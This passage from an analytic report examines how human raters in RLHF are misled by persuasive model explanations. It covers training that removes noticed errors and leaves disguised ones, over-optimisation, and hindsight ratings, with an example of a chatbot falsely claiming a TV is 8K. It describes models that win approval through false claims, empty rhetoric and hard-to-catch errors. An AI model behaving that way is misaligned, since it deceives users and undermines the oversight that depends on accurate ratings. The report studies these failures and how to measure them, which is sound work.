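The first two terms cover wrong answers that a rater had accepted (FP) or rejected (TN) without the working, and the last two cover right answers that a rater had rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). Accepting everything gives a score of 0.5.

On school arithmetic problems, the small model OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 96% of the time. When raters had rejected a wrong answer shown without its working, they still rejected it after seeing the working in 72% of cases for OLMo2-7B. For DeepSeek-V3 they did so in only 26% of cases, so the stronger model's working usually led them to abandon a correct judgement.

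Stronger models may therefore make errors that are harder to catch. However, a model that is right 96% of the time leaves few wrong answers to study, and those probably come from the hardest or most ambiguous questions. One exception to the pattern is Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest score of any model on the competition problems even though it was right 90% of the time. The evidence that preference training in particular hides errors is also mixed. In one model family, DPO made raters worse at catching wrong answers to arithmetic problems, but both figures for wrong answers varied across training stages and subjects.

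Changing the style of an explanation had little consistent effect. For factual questions, adding notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised the score for all three models tested. This makes sense because an annotator needs outside information to discover that a medical study is invented, however clearly the explanation describes it.

Plausible explanations can also mislead people with relevant training. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a study in which students judged AI answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions that no model answered correctly, 68% of the students' judgements marked an incorrect answer as correct. The students were judging which model had got the answer right, which may have encouraged them to pick one even when they had doubts.

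### Accuracy changes with the model

An annotator's accuracy depends on both the annotator and the answers being judged. This is a particular problem for RLHF, because training on the annotators' labels changes the answers they see next.

Suppose a model's first 100 wrong answers include 60 with obvious errors and 40 with disguised ones. Annotators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the disguised ones, or 66 in all. If training removed every answer they caught, 6 obvious and 28 disguised errors would remain. The same annotators, working just as carefully, would catch only about 41% of those. This can happen without anyone teaching the model to deceive, because training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others.

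Relying on the old test results could badly mislead a developer. In the earlier example, *t* was 80%, *f* was 40% and half the answers were right. If training raises *f* to 65%, roughly the change in Wen and colleagues' reading task, and changes nothing else, approval rises from 60% to 72.5%. Using the old value of *f*, the developer would calculate that 81% of the answers are now right, although the true share is still half.

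The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem called over-optimisation, in which training towards a substitute for the real goal first improves performance on the real goal and then worsens it. One of its examples is a model that learns to write long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating above 80%, while empty rhetoric, evasive wording and unverified claims became more common in a shopping task.

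Annotators can also change over time. Jain and colleagues gave annotators different kinds of AI help and found that showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better and raised the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%. But as the annotators gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

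The developer should therefore repeat the test whenever the model changes, using the new model's answers to questions with known solutions. This keeps *t* and *f* up to date for those questions. Errors may have become harder to see in answers that nobody can check than in those the test covers, because the developer can't correct the reward model there, and the test can't detect this difference.

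### Rating an answer after its consequences

When a user asks for advice, an annotator who rates the answer immediately has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the answer itself influences that prediction. Developers can sometimes avoid this by waiting to ask for the rating until the outcome is known.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the first kind of rating foresight and the second hindsight. In simplified form, they define the value of each as

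$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, and *U*(*s*) is how well things go for the user in that state. The difference is that foresight uses the probabilities *b*, the user's beliefs after reading the answer, while hindsight uses *P*, an estimate that the answer can't influence.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a chatbot recommends one that it falsely claims is 8K. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the shopper is 95% sure the claim is true, the foresight value of buying the set is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a false claim that training on later ratings would punish.

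Real consequences can take months to appear and may harm someone, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A large language model played the shopper, chose a product, was told whether it met the shopper's needs, and then rated the chatbot. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks, involving shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, a purchase scored −1 if it failed to meet the shopper's requirement. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. Training on immediate ratings made satisfaction rise steadily while this score fell below zero, whereas training on hindsight ratings raised both.

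They then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Participants received a requirement, asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
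| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not favor either chatbot, but the later ones differed by more than a point. This is strong evidence that an immediate rating can miss something that matters to the person giving it. It is weaker evidence about advice in general, because the "consequence" was a fact about the product that was already true. Showing participants the specifications before their first rating might have worked just as well.

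Developers could also ask users about real consequences. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. A company could contact such users months later, though those who reply may differ from those who don't.

### Regretting a good decision

Suppose the user who lost a job now has two offers. People who join the first company have a 90% chance of still having the job in a year, compared with 60% at the second. The jobs are otherwise the same. The chatbot recommends the first. The user accepts, the company closes after six months, and the user gives the advice one star.

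The rating may be an honest report of regret, but it is a poor measure of the advice, which was right given what anyone could have known at the time. Someone else might take the riskier job on bad advice, keep it, and give the advice five stars.

Liang and colleagues' definition deals with this in principle, because it averages over all possible outcomes instead of using one. Across many users in the same position, the first company would do better, by 90% to 60%. Individual labels are much less reliable. If a developer compared one user at each company, the two users would have the same outcome 58% of the time. The first user would do better 36% of the time and the second 6%, so when the outcomes differed, the user with the worse advice would do better one time in seven.

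Averaging works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a chatbot advises people to skip insurance against a loss that strikes one person in a thousand. If a developer follows up 500 users, there is a 61% chance that none of them has suffered the loss, in which case all of them may be pleased with the money they saved.

People also see only the results of the choice they made. The user at the failed company doesn't find out how the other job would have gone. In Liang and colleagues' study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they couldn't learn that the chatbot had put them off a suitable product.

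Simulation could help with all of these problems. A developer could show an annotator many possible results of the same decision, including rare ones and those of the option not taken, with the odds of each. But the simulator has to get the odds right. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors don't reward the chatbot for distorting its answers, as long as the errors don't depend on those answers. The errors can still bias the labels, because a simulator that underestimates how often new companies fail, for example, will always make advice to join them look better than it is.

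The developer can at least ask real users how things turned out and, separately, whether the advice was reasonable at the time. Regret may still affect the second answer, so it would help to remind users what they and the chatbot knew at the time of the decision.

### Which later judgement should count

Later judgements are not always better. Someone who leaves a steady job to retrain might regret it after two months, be glad after three years, and hardly care after ten. All three judgements could be careful and honest, yet support different labels. In Liang and colleagues' full definition, the user's value is a sum over a long period, with a discount that can give later events less weight. Whoever chooses the period and the discount decides how much the two bad months count against the good years.

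The definition also holds the person's preferences fixed, but advice can change them. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to care more about money and less about free time, and they take a demanding job. A year later they may be sincerely grateful, though their earlier self would have strongly objected. The later rating doesn't show which self was right, because the advice helped shape the preferences behind it.

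Designers can settle such questions without asking the user, as they do with the scoring rule in the shopping task. A person who bought a television without 8K and loved it would score −1. Someone who paid twice the lowest price for a suitable one would score 0.5, even if they gladly paid more for better sound. The rule makes sense in an experiment that gives everyone a fixed requirement, but real shoppers often discover what they want by looking.

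A developer who asks for a judgement later therefore still has to choose whose judgement to trust. Treating the first judgement as the mistake and the second as the correction assumes something about what counts as an error, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind can't be derived from behaviour alone. The assumption is easy to accept when the person has only learned that a television lacks 8K, but much harder when they have changed their mind about how to live.

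For private decisions, the user is best entitled to choose the standard. A developer could ask users at the start what result they would consider good and when to check for it, such as whether they still have their job a year later. That would stop the developer from picking whichever moment made the chatbot look best. However, users who learn something in the meantime may have good reason to change their answers.

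The user's claim is weaker when the answer affects other people. Someone who posts the joke about the senator's rented votes may be delighted a month later because thousands of people shared it. By then they know how their friends received the joke, but their judgement doesn't account for the effect on the senator, or on any readers who now believe the senator takes bribes.
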